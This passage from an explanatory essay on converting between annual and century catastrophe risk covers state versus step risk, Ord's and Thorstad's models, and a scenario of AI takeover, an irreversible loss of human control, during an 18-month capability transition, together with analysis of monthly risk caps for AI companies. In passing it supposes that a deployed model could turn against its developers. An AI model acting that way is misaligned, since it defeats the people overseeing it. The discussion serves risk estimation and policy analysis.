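If the annual rate is equally likely to be 0.3%, 1% or 3%, the chance of surviving a century is 74%, 37% or 5%, respectively. These chances average 38%, so the risk over the century is 62%. Converting the mean rate of 1.43% directly would instead give a risk of 76%.

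The 62% is very close to the 63% from a known 1%, but only because ignoring the uncertainty introduces two errors that nearly cancel over a century. The middle of this range is 1%, but its mean is higher, so using 1% understates the risk in the first year. Treating the rate as known overstates how quickly the risk builds up. In the urn example 1% was the mean, so nothing offset the second error. Anyone who converts a "best guess" should therefore find out whether it is a mean or the middle of a range.

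The weights should reflect the historical record, but only once. If someone chose equal weights without considering the 60 years that have passed without nuclear war, they should multiply each weight by the chance of 60 such years at that rate (84%, 55% and 16%). Rescaled to add up to 100%, the weights become about 54%, 35% and 10%, and the century risk falls from 62% to 46%. If the original weights already reflected those 60 years, the century risk stays at 62%.

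## What to do when the danger is concentrated in a few years, as AI risk may be

The averaging method in the previous section assumes the annual rate is unknown but fixed. Many people who worry about AI expect the rate to change, with most of the danger in the few years when AI overtakes human abilities. A century total can still be right in that case, but the annual rate calculated from it will be wrong for almost every year.

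### Adding up a changing hazard

The formula P = 1 − e^(−H) still works when the hazard rate changes. H is then the area under a graph of the hazard rate.

Someone who has annual probabilities instead of hazard rates can multiply each year's chance of survival. If the risk is 1% in the first year, 5% in the second and 20% in the third, the chance of surviving all three is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 75.2%, so the cumulative risk is 24.8%. Compounding the average of the three probabilities gives 23.8%, which is slightly too low because averaging is exact only for hazard rates.

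The three hazard curves in this table are very different, but each has a cumulative hazard of 0.182, which gives a century risk of one in six.

| Hazard rate | Risk in the first decade | Risk in the first century | Risk in the second century if the final rate continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% a year throughout | 1.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 1.8% a year for ten years, then zero | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
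| Rising steadily from zero to 0.36% a year | 0.2% | 16.7% | 31% |

Converting one in six to an annual rate silently picks the first row.

### State risks and step risks

The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) with distinguishing two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, so it grows with the time spent in that condition. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from going through a change, and its total does not generally depend on how long the change takes. The entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

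The risk from a single transition has no natural annual rate, because the rate depends on how long the transition takes. A total risk of 10% is equivalent to 5.1% a year if the transition takes two years, but 2.1% a year if it takes five.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model both state risk and step risk with a hazard function. For state risk, the hazard rate depends on the current level of technology, so moving through a range of technology twice as fast halves both the time spent there and the cumulative hazard from that range. For step risk, which they call transition risk, the hazard rate depends on the speed of progress. If it is proportional to speed, going twice as fast doubles the hazard rate and halves the time, which leaves the cumulative hazard unchanged. Going faster raises the cumulative hazard if two risky experiments are more dangerous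 at the same time than one after the other, and lowers it if they are less dangerous at the same time.

At any constant hazard rate above zero, H grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Long-run survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep H finite. For example, if the rate starts at 0.2% a year and halves every 50 years, H reaches only 0.144 over all future time. The chance that the catastrophe ever happens is then 13%, compared with 18% in the first century alone at a constant 0.2%.

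### Projecting one in six onto later centuries

Ord's estimate of a one in six risk over the next hundred years includes a one in ten risk from AI that is not aligned with human values. If the dangers are independent, all the dangers other than AI together carry a risk of about 7.4%, and AI accounts for 58% of the cumulative hazard. Both of Ord's figures are totals for the hundred years, so they are not a reason to expect the same risk in the following hundred, particularly if the transition to advanced AI happens only once.

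In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad examines what happens if the risk does repeat. The paper's "Simple Model", which Thorstad credits to Ord, gives every century the same risk r and the same value v, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. If r is one in six, the future is worth only five centuries like this one. The chance of surviving a thousand years is 16%, and the chance of surviving ten thousand is about one in 83 million.

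Suppose instead that the risk is one in six this century and 0.1% in each later century. The chance of surviving a thousand years rises to 83%, and of surviving ten thousand years to 75%. The expected number of centuries survived rises from five to 833. The risk this century is the same in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from the risk assumed for later centuries.

Ord supplied the constant-risk model but does not expect the risk to stay constant. Thorstad lists him among the writers who think humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end if people survive it. Ord's reason is that humanity may acquire virtues such as prudence and patience as it matures. Thorstad finds this too vague to support the enormous drop in risk the argument requires, and points out that future technologies could be more dangerous than today's.

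Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they will give up more consumption for safety. In one of their simulations, the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year, yet humanity has about a 65% chance of never causing its own existential catastrophe, because good policy eventually pushes the rate towards zero. Thorstad objected that an earlier version of their model treated consumption as the source of the danger, when most people who fear extinction blame technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model answers this objection. But it also assumes that governments make the best possible trade-off between consumption and safety, and Thorstad doubts that they will, since each country would prefer that others give up consumption instead.

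Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that AI itself could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the remaining risks. This is a large omission for anyone who, like Ord, attributes most of a one-in-six risk this century to AI. Including the argument would not justify a constant rate, though. If AI is the main danger, the risk after the AI transition depends on the kind of world it leaves behind, which can't be inferred from this century's total risk.

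### A steady risk plus one step

Steady risk and risk concentrated in a few years are easy to calculate separately. If the steady risk is 0.1% a year and a single transition in the first decade carries a further 10% risk, the chance of surviving the century is 0.999^100 × 0.9, or 81.4%, so the century risk is 18.6%. A constant risk of about 0.2% a year would give the same total.

| Period | Steady 0.1% a year plus a 10% step | Same century total spread evenly |
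|---|---|---|
| First decade | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| Next 90 years | 8.6% | 16.9% |
| Whole first century | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| Second century | 9.5% | 18.6% |

Each figure is conditional on survival up to the start of that period. The even rate understates the risk in the first decade by a factor of five and overstates it in every later period by a factor of about two. Someone who used it to decide how urgently to prepare would put off most of the work until after the danger had passed.

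The error in the first decade disappears if we don't know when the transition will come and treat all ten decades of the century as equally likely. The first decade then has a 10% chance of containing the transition, which carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, so the transition adds 1% to that decade's risk. Adding the steady risk brings the total to 2.0%, the same as the even rate gives. Hellman defends a constant rate for nuclear crises in the same way. But unlike those crises, this transition cannot recur, so the second-century risk is still 9.5%, and the even rate still gives twice that.

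The 10% might also include a chance that the transition does not happen this century. It could combine a 50% chance of a transition with a 20% risk if it happens. If the transition is then certain to happen in the second century, 56% of the worlds that survive the first will still face it. Their second-century risk averages 19.6%, slightly more than the even rate predicts. A forecaster who gives a step risk should therefore state separately how likely the step is within the period and how dangerous it would be.

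### Gan's 18-month scenario

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a much more concentrated case, the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan took the main inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the post's worked example, this period lasts 18 months if companies go at full speed, and carries a 75% risk of AI takeover.

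A 75% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, which Gan spreads very unevenly over time. The monthly hazard rate begins at 0.0047 and rises about 250-fold, reaching 1.20 by the time the 18 months are over. Two assumptions produce this rise. The first is that capability accelerates, because computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up the research that produces their successors. As a result, the second half of the progress happens in the last three months. The second assumption is that each unit of progress becomes more dangerous as capability grows.

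Someone who measured the first month's rate perfectly and held it constant would predict a risk of about 8% over the 18 months. If they used the final rate instead, they would predict a 70% risk in a single month and practically certain catastrophe over all 18.

Even the correct average misleads about when the risk falls. A constant hazard rate with the same 75% total risk would put the risk over the first 15 months at nearly 70%, but in Gan's scenario it is only about 29%. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months, so a world that survives the first 15 still has a 65% chance of catastrophe. Surviving those 15 months is only weak evidence that the rate is low, unlike the years of survival in the urn example, because most of the danger was expected later.

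These numbers are assumptions. The AI Futures Project offers the 75% "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment. Gan chose the hazard curve so that three quarters of the danger would fall in the second half of the progress, and calls the scenario's magnitudes judgments, not estimates. Gan also cites lower figures for the total. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and the median answers in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Samotsvety's figure covers more than 70 years, so it isn't directly comparable to 75% in 18 months.

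Gan reran the model with totals of 25%, 10% and 5%. A lower total scales down the whole hazard curve without changing its shape, so the first month remains just as poor a guide. Holding the first month's rate constant predicts about 0.6% when the total is 10%, and about 0.3% when it is 5%. A flatter curve would make the first month a better guide, but nobody has data on the real curve.

### What a monthly cap limits

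The AI Futures Project's post also proposes that outside assessors estimate the existential risk from each company and that the government require every company to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month.

The 1% comes from the same example. The group thinks this kind of regulation could cut the takeover risk from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three leading companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. The risk per company-month that compounds to 40% is 1 − 0.6^(1/54), or 0.94%, which rounds to 1%.

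The result depends on development taking 18 months, its length at full speed, but regulation is supposed to slow it down. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. If the companies used that year, development would take 30 months, and keeping the total risk at 40% would require an average risk of 0.57% per company per month. The next table shows the total risk if every company incurs exactly 1% a month.

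| Companies | 18 months | 30 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 26% | 70% |
| 3 | 42% | 60% | 97% |
| 5 | 60% | 78% | 99.8% |

A monthly cap therefore limits the total risk only if something else limits the number of months and companies. The cap would also have to be higher than 1%, because 1% is the average and, as the AI Futures Project notes, early months would probably carry less risk than later ones. A cap of 2% for three companies over 18 months would guarantee only that the total stayed below about 66%.

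The post compares its figure of 1% per month with the US aviation regulator's limit for a catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. Converted to an hourly rate, 1% a month is about 14 in a million, which is 14,000 times the aviation limit. Without the conversion, the ratio would wrongly come out as ten million.

Gan tested capping the combined hazard rate of three companies at 0.0492 a month, about 1.6% each, with a delay of up to a year. The cap alone guarantees only that the risk over 30 months stays below 77.2%, which is higher than the 75% risk at full speed. The actual risk depends on how the companies comply. If they slow down only when they reach the cap, and move the spare computing power into safety research, the risk is 64.5%. If they spend the first year entirely on safety research and then develop AI on the original schedule, with all spare computing power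 still going to safety, the risk is 2%.

A cap can even raise the total risk. When Gan made safety research a quarter as productive and kept the full-speed risk at 75%, companies that slowed down to stay under the cap fell 52 months behind schedule. They spent so long at a moderately dangerous level that the total risk rose to 95%. Gan suggests capping the cumulative hazard instead, which would limit the probability directly. For example, to keep the total risk below 10%, three companies would share a budget of 0.105, or 0.035 each for the whole period. A company that used up its share early would have to stop.

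### When AI risk behaves like a state risk

Some of the danger from AI may last long after the transition. One of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples of a dangerous state is a world in which many people can engineer pathogens. If AI gave people that ability, the risk of misuse would continue every year until better defences arrived, much as the risk of nuclear war continues while countries keep nuclear weapons.

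A lasting rise in the steady risk can largely undo the correction for a step. If the transition in the mixed example also raises the steady risk from 0.1% to 0.3% a year from the tenth year on, the risk is 32% in the first century and 26% in the second. Projecting the first century's total onto the second is then only six percentage points too high, whereas without the increase it was twice the correct figure.

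Loss of control can also be partly a state risk. In Gan's main scenario, half the hazard at full speed comes from operating the current model, which could turn against its developers on any day, and the other half comes from training stronger ones. The scenario assumes that all danger ends after 18 months, perhaps because an advanced AI that is still under control can help align its successors. Gan also tried a version in which the finished AI stays as dangerous to operate as it was at the end of the transition until further safety research reduces the risk. In that version, about five sixths of the cumulative hazard comes after the 18 months. The hazard rate still halves about every eight months, because Gan assumes safety research continues at a steady pace. If the research stopped helping, the rate would stay constant and the ordinary conversion formula would apply from then on.

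There may also be more than one step. Twenty generations of AI that each carry a 0.5% risk give a total risk of 9.5%, nearly the same as a single 10% step. If new generations keep arriving at a steady pace and each is as dangerous as the last, a constant annual rate describes the risk well. Treating AI as a single step therefore assumes that one transition is far more dangerous than those that follow, or that surviving it makes the later ones safe.
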